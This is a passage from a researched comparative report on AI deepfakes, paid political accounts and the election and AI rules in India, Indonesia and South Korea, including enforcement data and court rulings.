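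Proxy pages are a separate problem because they involve paid advertising. Kumar Sambhav and Nayantara Ranganathan (2022), writing for Al Jazeera, analysed more than 500,000 political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram from February 2019 to November 2020. At least 23 advertisers that hid their identity or had no declared tie to the BJP spent about 58 million rupees promoting it. Their advertisements had 1.31 billion views, nearly as many as the advertisements declared by the party and its candidates. Advertisements from equivalent pages for Congress had about 74 million. Meta replied that it applies its policies uniformly, whatever an advertiser's politics. The data do not show whether the BJP directed the spending.

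The law does little to discourage this. It is an offence to pay for an advertisement promoting a candidate without the candidate's written authority, but the maximum fine is 10,000 rupees, a little over $100. India caps spending by candidates but not by parties. The Commission requires parties and candidates to have their online advertisements approved in advance, but this has no effect on advertisers who claim to be neither.

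Stricter rules for official accounts may also push material towards unofficial ones. After the Assam shooting video, a BJP functionary in Delhi told ThePrint that several unofficial accounts post such content but the party could not. The October 2025 advisory requires parties to remove misleading AI content from their official channels and to keep records of their own AI material. Neither duty covers a reel from an account like Politooons unless someone proves that the party runs the account.

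### The army-linked network

The most serious allegation concerns a state agency, the Indian army. In September 2023 the Washington Post reported that Facebook investigators in the United States had found a network of fake accounts praising the army's conduct in Kashmir and attacking Kashmiri journalists, and had traced it to the Chinar Corps, the army formation based in Srinagar. According to the Post's sources, executives in Facebook's India office objected to removing the network because they feared angering the government and putting local staff at risk of prosecution. The network kept running for about a year before Facebook removed it without its usual public notice.

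The Post relied largely on unnamed current and former employees, but other evidence supports part of its story. In 2022 Twitter suspended 1,198 accounts that had spread similar messages. *My Heart Belongs to Kashmir*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's report on those accounts, described a covert operation in favour of the Indian army and noted how closely its messages matched the Chinar Corps's own, but did not attribute it to the corps. The army has not acknowledged running either network. Neither network was campaigning in an election, so they would not have broken the Model Code even if the army's role were proved.

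Commercial interest may have affected Facebook's decisions more directly in another case. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2020 that Ankhi Das, the company's top policy official in India, had opposed applying its hate speech rules to a BJP politician and had told staff that punishing the party's politicians would harm business in the country. Facebook said that it enforced its policies without regard to party, and banned the politician the following month. If the reports are accurate, Facebook's hopes for the Indian market made it lenient towards the ruling party, which would look much the same to voters as a government softening its rules to attract a company.

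### The warnings about 2027

Seven states, most of them governed by the BJP, are due to vote between February and December 2027: Goa, Gujarat, Himachal Pradesh, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that officials of the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence service, warned in October 2026 that "anti-national elements" would flood the campaigns with deepfakes of politicians. They expected output to rise from five or ten videos a day to between 100 and 150, mostly to overwhelm fact-checkers. The main targets would be rural voters, reached through WhatsApp and cloned-voice calls. One official said the culprits were both across the border and inside India, but did not list parties among them.

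The Election Commission has given similar warnings. In July 2026 it trained several hundred media officers from the states. At one session Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi blamed "motivated actors" for using deepfakes to erode trust in institutions (NewKerala's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026)), and he repeated the message five days later (Prokerala's *Every action of ECI is based on the Constitution and electoral laws* (2026)).

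Foreign operations have targeted India. In April 2019 Facebook removed 103 pages, groups and accounts that it linked to employees of the Pakistani military's media wing. But the Intelligence Bureau officials spoke anonymously and gave no basis for their numbers. The AI attack videos in Bihar and Assam whose source has been identified came from the official accounts of Indian parties.

Politicians targeted by AI videos can go to court themselves. In August 2026 a court in Chandigarh gave Meta 72 hours to remove an AI video that placed the face of Sukhpal Singh Khaira, a Congress legislator in Punjab, on a fabricated body (OECD's *Court Orders Meta to Remove Defamatory AI-Generated Video of Punjab MLA* (2026)). This remedy works for an individual whose likeness has been misused, but it is much less useful to a community that a video depicts as invaders, because no single member can easily sue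 for defamation.

The Commission announced the 2022 elections in Goa, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand on 8 January, about a month before the first vote. If it follows the same calendar for the next elections, the Model Code will not apply to anything the parties post there before January 2027.

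## Indonesia: an AI roadmap, AI campaign avatars and paid political accounts

India's Election Commission has at least told parties in writing to label AI material, but neither Indonesia's election law nor its campaign regulations mentioned AI when the country elected a president and parliament on 14 February 2024. The winning presidential candidate, Prabowo Subianto, had appeared on billboards as an AI-made cartoon, and a party in his coalition had published an AI video of the late dictator Suharto. As president, Prabowo has to approve Indonesia's first national AI rules, but he had not signed them by the end of October 2026.

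### What the roadmap is for

The rules are a National AI Roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and a companion text on AI ethics. Both are draft presidential regulations, which the president can issue without a vote in parliament. The roadmap grew out of a 2025 white paper on ethics, talent, infrastructure, data, research and investment. The OECD's policy database summarises that paper under the title *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026).

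Under the draft, ministries and regional governments would adopt AI, especially in the president's own programmes, according to Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026). In the $15 billion free meals scheme, AI would design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene and detect irregularities. Better monitoring would be welcome, since tens of thousands of children got food poisoning in 2025 and the authorities arrested the scheme's head in June 2026. A "sovereign AI fund", run mainly by the new state wealth fund, Danantara, would provide some of the money for AI. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, two lawyers who summarised the draft, add that investors would have to include plans for developing local talent.

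In the draft, the government estimates that AI could add $366 billion, or 12 percent, to GDP by 2030. For both figures to hold, the economy would have to reach about $3 trillion by then, roughly twice its present size. The consultancy Kearney published the same $366 billion estimate in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so it is a forecast of what AI in general might add rather than an estimate of this roadmap's effect.

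Officials want Indonesia to be more than a market for foreign products. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, a director general at the communications ministry, said in August that the value added should "be created in Indonesia and for Indonesia", as Kurniawan (2026) reports in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI in Jakarta, told Reuters that the country might remain a consumer of foreign products because it lacks chips and skilled workers. Chips became harder to get on 16 November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences to export some AI chips and servers to Indonesia, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026).

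Wahyudi Djafar, who wrote parts of the plan, told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft had also contributed to it. A good deal of Indonesia's paid political posting takes place on Meta's platforms.

### Two announcements that the draft was finished

The communications ministry moved its deadline for publishing the roadmap from mid-2025 to October 2025, and then to early 2026 (Juwita, 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move*). In October 2025, the minister, Meutya Hafid, said her staff had completed the draft in August and sent it to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president's signature.

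In February 2026 the ethics regulation was 90 percent complete and awaiting the president, according to *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026). On 27 July the ministry announced that the government had finished drafting (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*, 2026). The next day the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said that other ministries had completed their review and only presidential approval remained. Yet according to a statement on 30 October, the government was still "formulating" both texts (Antara News, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare*, 2026).

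Officials have not explained the delay. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that US technology companies were pressing the government over the rules in June, which might account for some of it. But the roadmap, which should appeal to investors, is as late as the ethics rules. A president who wanted to please investors at the expense of safeguards could have signed only the roadmap.

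### Synthetic media in the drafts

Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, has an article-by-article summary of the ethics draft dated 27 January 2026. The draft sorts uses of AI into three classes:

- Unacceptable uses threaten users' safety and human rights. The examples are real-time face recognition in public without a legal basis, and social scoring.
- High-risk uses involve sensitive personal data, such as health or biometric data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, employment, law enforcement or other sensitive areas.
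- Low-risk uses pose minimal or no threat. The examples are a chatbot that gives office hours and a shop's product recommendations.

The summary lists no provision on elections or campaigns. A campaign video that clones a politician's face and voice might count as high-risk, because faces and voices can be biometric data. Nezar said in August that developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks from the design stage, notify users and label AI-generated content. Even then, companies would assess their own systems, and a ministry that received a complaint could forward it to the company concerned. The draft contains no licensing requirements or sanctions and gives ministries and companies two years to prepare. Government bodies would also have to report AI risks, including deepfakes, but those reports could come too late to help voters.

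The monitoring rules would not apply to AI used for strategic and sensitive matters of national defence and security, an exemption that could matter for influence operations. If the army ran a network of accounts with AI-generated faces and called it a security matter, the ministry would have no duty under this text to investigate.

The roadmap touches on campaigns only indirectly. Fitrianggraeni and Putri list hoax detection among its fast-track projects, alongside food price forecasts and tuberculosis screening. A hoax detector run by ministries might help fact-checkers, but ministers would have a stake in which claims it flagged.

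Some of those involved in the drafting did not want strict law. Hammam Riza heads CORIKA, an AI research and industry body that played an important part in the drafting. In VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*, he argues against rushing into "hard law" and for better use of existing rules. Nezar said in October that the government wanted to map developments first so that regulation would not become "overly burdensome".

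The government intends to write a general AI law after the presidential regulation, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). On 17 November a parliamentary commission asked for an AI bill to be included in the 2027 legislative programme, as Putra (2026) reports in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*. The chair of the legislation committee replied that the bill could go on the short-term list only if the academic paper that must accompany it was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list.

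### The cuddly general

Prabowo, a former special forces general and once Suharto's son-in-law, ran for president as a fiery nationalist in 2014 and 2019 and lost both times. The army had dismissed him in 1998 over the abduction of democracy activists. He has denied wrongdoing, and no court has tried him. In the 2024 race, his campaign presented him as *gemoy*, slang for cute or cuddly. Its main image was a chubby-cheeked cartoon of Prabowo and his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the eldest son of then-President Joko Widodo. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the campaign had made the cartoon with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The cartoon appeared on billboards, shirts and stickers and across TikTok, along with clips of Prabowo dancing.

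The cartoon was obviously a drawing, so neither a ban on deceptive deepfakes nor the realism test that Brazil's electoral court adopted in September 2026 would have covered it. Critics complained instead that it replaced his human rights record with a joke. More than half of registered voters were millennials or younger, and many of them were not yet adults in 1998.

Gerindra, the party Prabowo chairs, used AI more awkwardly in a television advertisement about free meals. The law bars children from taking part in campaigns, so the advertisement showed AI-generated children. The rule is meant to protect real children from exploitation, and the campaign could reasonably say that it had not exploited any. But viewers may not have understood that the grateful pupils were not real.

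Candidates also used AI in ways that voters could not have detected. Reuters found that about 700 legislative candidates had used Pemilu.AI, an Indonesian service built on OpenAI's models, to write speeches and plan local strategy, although OpenAI's terms prohibited their use for political campaigning. A labelling rule for images and audio would not have covered these uses.

Prabowo and Gibran won 58.6 percent of the vote in a three-way race. An exit poll by the newspaper Kompas put their share among the youngest voters at about 66 percent. The avatar may have helped with that group, but Widodo had approval ratings above 70 percent, his son Gibran was on the ticket, and his government was distributing large amounts of social aid during the campaign. The exit poll cannot separate the avatar's effect from these factors, and Widodo's backing seems to better explain most of Prabowo's gain since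 2019.

### Suharto asks for votes

On 6 January 2024 Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted an AI-generated video on X in which Suharto, who died in 2008, urged Indonesians to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto had ruled for three decades with Golkar as his political vehicle, after an army-led purge that killed at least half a million people. The video ran for about three minutes and had more than 4.7 million views on X within about a month, according to CNN. Aksa's caption disclosed the use of AI.

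The video was therefore labelled, and it used the likeness of a figure from the party's history. India's advisories would allow such a video, but Brazil's resolution would ban it in campaign advertising. Golkar's vote share rose from 12.3 percent in 2019 to 15.3 percent, but the party belonged to Prabowo's coalition and benefited from his popularity, so the increase is not evidence that the video worked.

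Some fakes were plainly deceptive. In January 2024 an audio clip circulated in which the head of the NasDem party seemed to scold the party's presidential candidate, Anies Baswedan. Anies's team said it was fake.

Officials had few rules to apply to any of this at the time. The General Elections Commission (KPU) runs the vote and writes campaign regulations, while a separate agency, Bawaslu, supervises and receives complaints. The 2017 Election Law bans campaigns from insulting people over religion, ethnicity or race and from inciting violence. The KPU's 2023 campaign regulation required campaigns to register their official social media accounts, up to 20 on each platform, but did not mention AI or unregistered accounts. In December 2023 the communications ministry issued an advisory circular on AI ethics, which carried no penalties.

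### The ruling on "excessively" altered images

On 2 January 2025 the Constitutional Court partly granted a petition by Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer, against several provisions of the Election Law. The law defines campaigning as an effort to persuade voters by offering a vision, a mission, programmes or the contestant's "self-image". The judges held that any photograph or picture used as self-image must be original and not excessively manipulated with AI. They reasoned that heavily altered images could mislead voters and damage their ability to choose freely.

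The question had come up in 2019, before AI was involved, when a losing candidate for the regional senate complained that his rival, Evi Apita Maya, had edited her ballot photograph to make herself look unnaturally attractive. The court dismissed the case. After the 2025 ruling, a similar complaint would have a clearer legal basis, at least if the candidate had used AI.

The ruling binds every election body, but it reinterprets a definition and leaves most of the practical questions open.

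| Question | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| A candidate's own AI-altered photograph | Unlawful if the alteration is "excessive", a word the court did not define |
| An obvious cartoon such as the *gemoy* avatar | Unclear; nobody takes it for an original, yet AI has changed the candidate a great deal |
| A dead leader who endorses a party | Probably outside the ruling, since he is not a contestant |
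| A fake of an opponent | Outside its wording, which concerns a contestant's own image |
| Cloned voices | Outside its wording, which refers to photographs and pictures |
| Labels | No requirement |
| Penalties | None in the ruling |

Read strictly, the ruling would bar a candidate from using AI to smooth his own wrinkles but would not cover a fake recording of his rival taking a bribe. Prosecutors could still charge the recording's maker under other laws, but for an ordinary crime rather than a breach of campaign rules.

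Parliament can fill these gaps when it revises the Election Law, which it has to do because the same court ordered in June 2025 that national and local elections be held separately from 2029. Many Indonesians doubt the court's neutrality. In October 2023 it created an exception to the minimum age for presidential and vice-presidential candidates that allowed Gibran, then 36, to run. The chief justice, Anwar Usman, was Widodo's brother-in-law, and an ethics panel removed him as chief justice for taking part in the case.

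### How a buzzer campaign works

Parties put their names to the AI videos of 2024, whereas paid accounts, known as buzzers, usually hide who is behind them. The practice began as marketing around 2009, when companies paid popular Twitter users to mention their brands. In 2017 the Centre for Innovation Policy and Governance, a Jakarta research group, described how political campaigns had adopted it, starting with the 2012 election for governor of Jakarta.

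The most detailed public account of payments comes from a criminal case. In May 2025 the Attorney General's Office arrested M. Adhiya Muzakki, whom it accused of running a "cyber army" to discredit its corruption investigations into tin, sugar and palm oil. The steps below are the prosecutors' allegations.

1. The client was a defence lawyer, Marcella Santoso, who wanted public opinion to turn against the prosecutors.
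2. She paid Adhiya 864.5 million rupiah (about $52,000) through an employee and a courier.
3. Adhiya recruited about 150 buzzers and divided them into five teams.
4. He supplied the material, and the buzzers posted negative comments about the investigations on TikTok, Instagram and Twitter.
5. Each buzzer received about 1.5 million rupiah, or $90.

If each buzzer was paid only once, the whole group cost 225 million rupiah, and about three-quarters of the money stayed with the coordinator or went on other costs. Coordinators have reason to protect that margin by keeping clients and buzzers apart, so a buzzer caught by police may not know who ordered the campaign.

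Interviews suggest that political work follows a similar pattern. A man who called himself Alex told the Guardian in 2018 that he had been on a team of more than 20 people working to re-elect Jakarta's governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, in 2017. Each ran five Facebook accounts, five Twitter accounts and one Instagram account, for about $280 a month. The organisers expected 60 to 120 tweets a day from each person, so 20 people could produce 1,200 to 2,400. The Oxford Internet Institute's inventory recorded payments in Indonesia from 1 million to 50 million rupiah, and the highest presumably went to people with large followings.

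Indonesian and Dutch researchers including Wijayanto and Ward Berenschot interviewed dozens of people in the trade. They reported in the magazine Inside Indonesia in 2021 that coordinators set the theme, hashtag and posting time, often in a WhatsApp group. Content creators write posts and make memes for others to copy. Influencers post under their own names, and buzzers with anonymous accounts repost until the hashtag trends, then attack critics in the replies. Journalists who see the trend may report it as public opinion.

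AI could make several of these jobs cheaper, especially the writing. There is little evidence on how far Indonesian coordinators have already replaced people with software, and at $90 a person they have less to save by doing so than a campaign in a richer country would.

### Campaigns for government policies

Wijayanto and his colleagues focused on campaigns that supported government positions. One defended the 2019 revision of the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) law, which reduced the agency's independence. Others promoted the reopening of the economy during the pandemic and the 2020 Job Creation Law, which loosened labour and environmental rules.

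The researchers combined their interviews with network maps from Drone Emprit, a monitoring service founded by Ismail Fahmi. The service collects public posts by keyword and draws a link whenever one account reposts another. Spontaneous arguments produce links that run in many directions and appear over many hours, while a paid campaign produces a dense group of accounts that repost the same few sources within minutes and have few connections to anyone else. During the KPK debate, such groups pushed hashtags supporting the revision and others implying that religious extremists had infiltrated the agency.

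A network map can reveal coordination but cannot prove payment, since unpaid volunteers may also post together on request, as those of India's BJP do. The interviews provide evidence of payment, but the people who agreed to talk are not a random sample, and many did not know who the client was. Together, the two methods provide good evidence that paid networks supported these policies. They do not prove that ministers ordered the campaigns, because a business group that wanted the Job Creation Law also had reason to pay for them.

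In August 2020 Indonesia Corruption Watch, a campaign group, searched the government's procurement records and found 90.45 billion rupiah (about $6 million) of spending on influencers since 2017. Most of it came from the tourism ministry, though, and paying celebrities to promote tourism is ordinary advertising. The same month several musicians and presenters posted the hashtag #IndonesiaButuhKerja ("Indonesia needs jobs"). Some apologised after critics pointed out that it promoted the Job Creation bill, and the singer Ardhito Pramono said that he had taken payment without being told of the connection to the bill.

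These campaigns do not always persuade people. In an October 2019 poll by the Indonesian Survey Institute, about 71 percent of respondents who knew about the revised KPK law thought it would weaken the agency. But parliament had passed the revision three weeks earlier, and legislators may have needed only the appearance of a divided public to pass it.

### The Papua networks

Platforms' takedown notices provide stronger evidence about accounts that support the state. Most of it concerns Papua, where an independence movement has fought Indonesian rule for decades.

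| Date | Platform | What it removed | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Facebook | 800 Facebook accounts, 207 pages, 546 groups, 208 Instagram accounts | Links to Saracen, an online syndicate whose leaders the police had arrested |
| October 2019 | Facebook | 69 Facebook accounts, 42 pages, 34 Instagram accounts | Links to InsightID, a Jakarta media firm; about $300,000 of advertisements; posts about Papua |
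| April 2020 | Twitter | 795 accounts | Fake accounts that spread pro-government content and material from suspect news sites |

The journalists Benjamin Strick and Famega Syavira exposed the InsightID network before Facebook acted. They matched website registrations, phone numbers and employees' profiles to the firm. InsightID said it was defending Indonesia against separatist falsehoods. Facebook did not name the firm's client.

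The army's role is clearer in a different operation. In January 2020 Reuters traced ten websites that posed as independent news outlets about Papua to a campaign that members of the military funded and ran. The sites praised the security forces and attacked their critics. Readers had no way of knowing where the stories came from, so they could not discount them as they could a military press release.

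Widodo's spokesman, Fadjroel Rachman, denied in February 2021 that the government employed buzzers. His chief of staff, Moeldoko, had described pro-government buzzers in October 2019 as supporters defending their leader, and said that they were no longer needed. Both statements could be literally true if the money came from parties, businesspeople or units that the palace did not supervise, but they leave open who paid for $300,000 of advertisements on Papua.

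None of these operations was campaigning for votes at the time, so the KPU's limit on campaign accounts would not have applied even if someone had identified the client.

### Whom the police arrest

Indonesian police investigate online speech, often quickly. They mainly use the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law) of 2008, which punishes defamation, hate speech and some false statements. Amnesty International counted more than 500 people charged under it between 2019 and 2024 for expressing opinions.

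In May 2025 the police detained an art student at the Bandung Institute of Technology who had posted an AI-made image of Prabowo and Widodo kissing. They cited an article of the ITE Law that bans manipulating electronic data to make it appear authentic and carries up to 12 years in prison. They released her after five days, following public criticism and an apology. Few people could have believed the image was real. Prosecutors have charged nobody over the AI material that parties published in 2024, most of which was also obviously AI-made or labelled.

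In other AI cases, people lost money. In early 2025 police arrested two men in Lampung province over deepfakes of Prabowo that offered government aid to viewers who first paid a fee. One of the men had deceived about 100 people. Investigators could follow the victims' payments, but political deepfakes involve no such payments.

The organised networks police broke up in 2017 and 2018, Saracen and the Muslim Cyber Army, had attacked Widodo's government. Police described Saracen as a business with some 800,000 accounts that charged clients about 72 million rupiah per campaign. A court convicted its alleged leader, Jasriadi, only of illegally accessing someone else's account and sentenced him to ten months. No client went to prison, and nobody has reported a comparable prosecution of a network that supported the government.

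The case against Adhiya shows that prosecutors can trace a paid network from client to buzzer when they want to. His alleged campaign targeted the prosecutors' own office. They charged him with obstructing corruption investigations because Indonesia has no offence of secretly paying people to manipulate opinion.

### Proposals since 2025

Most of the recent proposals would also restrict users and critics more than organisers.

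In September 2025, after weeks of deadly protests over legislators' allowances, a Gerindra legislator proposed limiting each person to one account per platform. The communications ministry said it was studying the idea, partly to deal with buzzers. The limit would make it harder to run five fake accounts, but it would not stop a coordinator from paying 150 people to use their own. It would also expose whistle-blowers and other people who need a second, anonymous account.

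In January 2026 Yusril Ihza Mahendra, the coordinating minister for legal affairs, said the government was preparing a bill against disinformation and foreign propaganda. A law about foreign propaganda would not have covered InsightID, an Indonesian firm, or the ten websites that Reuters linked to the Indonesian army. A new criminal code took effect the same month, under which insulting the president can be punished with up to three years in prison if he files a complaint.

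Parliament's commission on defence and communications is still working on cyber security and broadcasting bills, which Putra notes come ahead of any AI bill.

In April 2025, by contrast, the Constitutional Court narrowed the ITE Law. It ruled that state institutions, companies and groups cannot be victims of defamation under the law, and that a false online statement is a crime under its public disturbance clause only if it causes disorder in the physical world. Both rulings protect citizens who criticise the government, but they also make it harder to use the law against buzzers who spread falsehoods, unless the falsehoods target a particular person.

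### Why organisers rarely face charges

One explanation is that the politicians who would have to write the law hire buzzers themselves. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen buzzers and consultants before the 2019 election and found that both presidential camps used buzzer teams, though both denied it. A law against covert paid campaigning would therefore inconvenience almost every party in parliament. Incumbents have a further advantage because they control the police. The pattern of prosecutions fits this explanation well, but there are few cases. The anti-government networks in 2017 also spread unusually violent religious hatred, which would have attracted police attention under any president.

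The design of the law also matters. The ITE Law requires a specific unlawful post, and a hashtag or a paid post praising a new labour law is legal. The hidden payment harms voters, but neither the ITE Law nor the Election Law requires disclosure by accounts that a campaign has not registered. This explanation is closely tied to the first, since legislators amended the ITE Law in 2016 and again in January 2024, at the height of the campaign, and left the gap open both times.

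Limited capacity is a weaker explanation. Experts who spoke to MLex about the AI ethics rules doubted that Indonesia had the institutions to enforce them, and Bawaslu has short deadlines and few technical staff to examine suspect clips. But the police found the Bandung student within days, and the Attorney General's Office counted Adhiya's buzzers and their wages. In January 2026 the communications ministry blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual deepfakes, and restored it about three weeks later after promises of better safeguards. The state has acted quickly in several areas, but not against paid political networks that support it.

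The wish for AI investment explains the buzzer problem least, because paid political accounts were thriving a decade before the roadmap. It more plausibly explains why the ethics draft is mild, relying on self-assessment and imposing no sanctions, given who contributed to the roadmap and what Nezar has said about burdens. Indonesia's trade terms with the United States may also have made officials more careful with American platforms. Yet the ministry blocked an American chatbot while the drafts were pending, and no published account describes investors asking the government to remove an election clause.

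Domestic interests are at least as visible in the AI rules. Meutya, whose ministry wrote them, and Dave Laksono, deputy chair of the commission that asked in November for an AI bill, are both Golkar politicians. Laksono called a law urgent and pointed out that Malaysia and Singapore were ahead. Golkar also gained the most attention from a synthetic endorsement in 2024, and neither politician has publicly proposed a rule that would have stopped it. Indonesia's medium-term legislative list runs until 2029, the year of the next presidential election, so a bill placed on it could still be pending when the campaign begins.

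## South Korea: a 90-day deepfake ban beside a large AI programme

South Korea has the strongest AI industry of the four countries, and it makes realistic AI campaign material a crime in the 90 days before a vote. If pursuing an AI industry led states to loosen their election rules, South Korea would be a likely place to see it. A former head of its intelligence service and a sitting provincial governor have both served time for online manipulation, whereas no Indonesian politician or official is known to have gone to prison for running paid political accounts.

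### Spending and the AI Basic Act

President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. His government's budget proposal for 2026 included 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, three times the 2025 amount. A separate National Growth Fund is meant to put 150 trillion won of public and private money into strategic industries over five years, including about 30 trillion for AI. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the government and four Korean companies.

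The science ministry also runs a contest to build national foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks. It chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two in January 2026. One was Naver, which runs the country's largest news portal and had used a component from a Chinese model.

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose systems affect areas such as hiring, lending or medical care must manage risks and keep a human in charge, but elections are not among the areas the act lists. The act also requires companies to tell users when something was made with generative AI, and to do so clearly if the image, sound or video is hard to distinguish from reality. Only companies that offer AI products have this duty, so if a campaign worker makes a clip with an image generator, the company behind the generator must label it and the worker has no duty under the act.

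The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Industry had wanted more leniency. In a December 2025 survey of about 100 AI start-ups, nearly all said they were not ready to comply, and a legislator from Lee's Democratic Party had proposed postponing the duties for three years. Civil society groups complained that the act was already too weak because it bans no use of AI.

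The grace period is a concession to industry, and it was in force during South Korea's local elections on 3 June 2026. A company that left labels off its tool's output at that time risked no fine under the act, but the election law had no grace period.

### From "AI Yoon" to a ban

Parliament wrote the election rule in response to the use of a synthetic avatar of Yoon Suk Yeol. In the 2022 presidential race, the conservative People Power Party (PPP) released videos in which the avatar of Yoon, its candidate, gave cheeky answers to voters' questions. The videos were popular with people in their twenties and thirties. That June, after Yoon had become president, some PPP candidates in local elections used the avatar to make it seem that he had endorsed them. Presidents may not campaign for candidates, but the National Election Commission, which runs elections and enforces the election law, could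 do little because the law had no penalty for such videos.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), members of a parliamentary committee discussing the issue in late 2023 first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label, partly because it could make campaigns cheaper. The committee moved to a ban after Jang Dong-hyeok of the PPP argued that fake videos were hard to define and easy to abuse. Legislators looked at California's 60-day limit but took the 90 days from an existing rule on their own activity reports. The ban did not solve the problem of definition, since a court still has to decide which videos it covers.

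Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act took effect on 29 January 2024. It prohibits producing, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, if the purpose is election campaigning. The AI Basic Act describes deepfakes in almost the same words but requires only a label.

The ban covers only deepfakes used for campaigning. The Commission's 2026 casebook (중앙선거관리위원회, *정치관계법 사례예시집*) defines campaigning as acts meant to get someone elected or defeated, and excludes simple statements of opinion about an election. It cites a Supreme Court ruling that judges must assess the purpose from the voter's point of view. South Koreans may campaign online all year, so a ban limited to the 13-day official campaign in 2026 would have missed most online material.

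| Content used for campaigning | Earlier than 90 days before the vote | Last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI clip with a label | Legal | Crime: up to seven years in prison, or a fine of 10–50 million won |
| Realistic AI clip without a label | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won | Same crime |
| Realistic AI clip with false claims about a candidate | Separate offence of spreading false information, even with a label | Both offences |
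| Obvious cartoon | Outside the deepfake rules | Outside the deepfake rules |

Legislators wanted harsher punishment for unlabelled false clips than for labelled ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. In a February 2026 case, Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a fake news report in which an AI-made presenter said that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. The 90-day period did not start until 5 March, but the Commission could still report him to the police for spreading false information. He withdrew two weeks later.

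### How the Commission finds and removes posts

Since December 2025, a team of 440 people at the Commission has searched for false and defamatory material. The team also uses Aegis, a detection program that the National Forensic Service developed with a state-funded electronics institute. Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes* (2025) reports that the forensic service used its model for 15 formal analyses in the first half of 2025 and credited it with helping to remove more than 10,000 posts. In this respect, the country's investment in AI has helped it enforce its election law.

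When the Commission finds an illegal post, it asks the platform to delete it, and the platform must comply without delay. The platform or the person who posted it can object within three days. Indian platforms and users have no comparable right when an officer sends a removal notice. The Commission can also issue a warning or refer the case to investigators.

Foreign platforms comply less well. Commission data on four elections between 2022 and 2025 show 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds, of which 11,105 (about 4 percent) were still online, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had some of the worst records. The Commission also has trouble finding posts in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

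Prosecutions were slow to start. In May 2025 the Commission filed a complaint against a person accused of posting images of candidates in prison uniforms 35 times and uploading ten videos with AI-made newsreaders (The Asia Business Daily, *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*). That December, a local commission in North Gyeongsang province fined two people 5 million won each, the first enforcement of its kind, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). Only a court can punish a breach of the ban, so these fines were presumably for missing labels.

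### What the removal figures count

| Election | Time the ban applied before the vote | Deepfake posts the Commission asked platforms to delete | People police investigated over deepfakes | People police referred to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | About 10 weeks | 388 | Not published | None indicted by April 2025 |
| President, June 2025 | About 9 weeks | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
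| Local, June 2026 | 13 weeks | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

The deletion figure for 2026 comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, and the police figures come from 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. Deletions and police cases both rose, but neither measures how much harm deepfakes did.

The ban has not always lasted the full 90 days. It began 18 days late in 2024 because the law was new, and it covered only 60 days in 2025 because the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office 60 days before the election to replace him. In the week to 27 May 2026, the Commission made about 210 requests a day. If it kept up that pace until the vote, the 2026 total would be about 11,800. That is more than in 2025, but the daily average would be lower, at about 130 compared with about 170.

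The figures also depend on how many people search, how good the tools are and how broadly officials read the law. One person who posts the same picture 35 times can add 35 to the total. Like the fact-checkers' tallies in Brazil, the total does not reflect how many people saw each post. It also mostly misses deepfakes in private chats, which may be more persuasive because they come from friends.

The figures also do not separate trivial material from serious material. In May 2026 an AI image showed a man from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He looked like the party's candidate Cho Kuk, whose campaign denied making the image. Thousands of people saw it. It made Cho seem humble, but it is hard to say what harm it did.

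Only 35 of the 8,832 requests made by 20 May 2026 had led to a complaint, a request for investigation or a warning. Deepfakes were also a small part of the Commission's work in 2024, when it requested about 73,000 deletions of all kinds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online*. In 2026, police investigated 8,192 people over the election, 87 of them (about 1 percent) over deepfakes.

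### Satire, fans and candidates' own avatars

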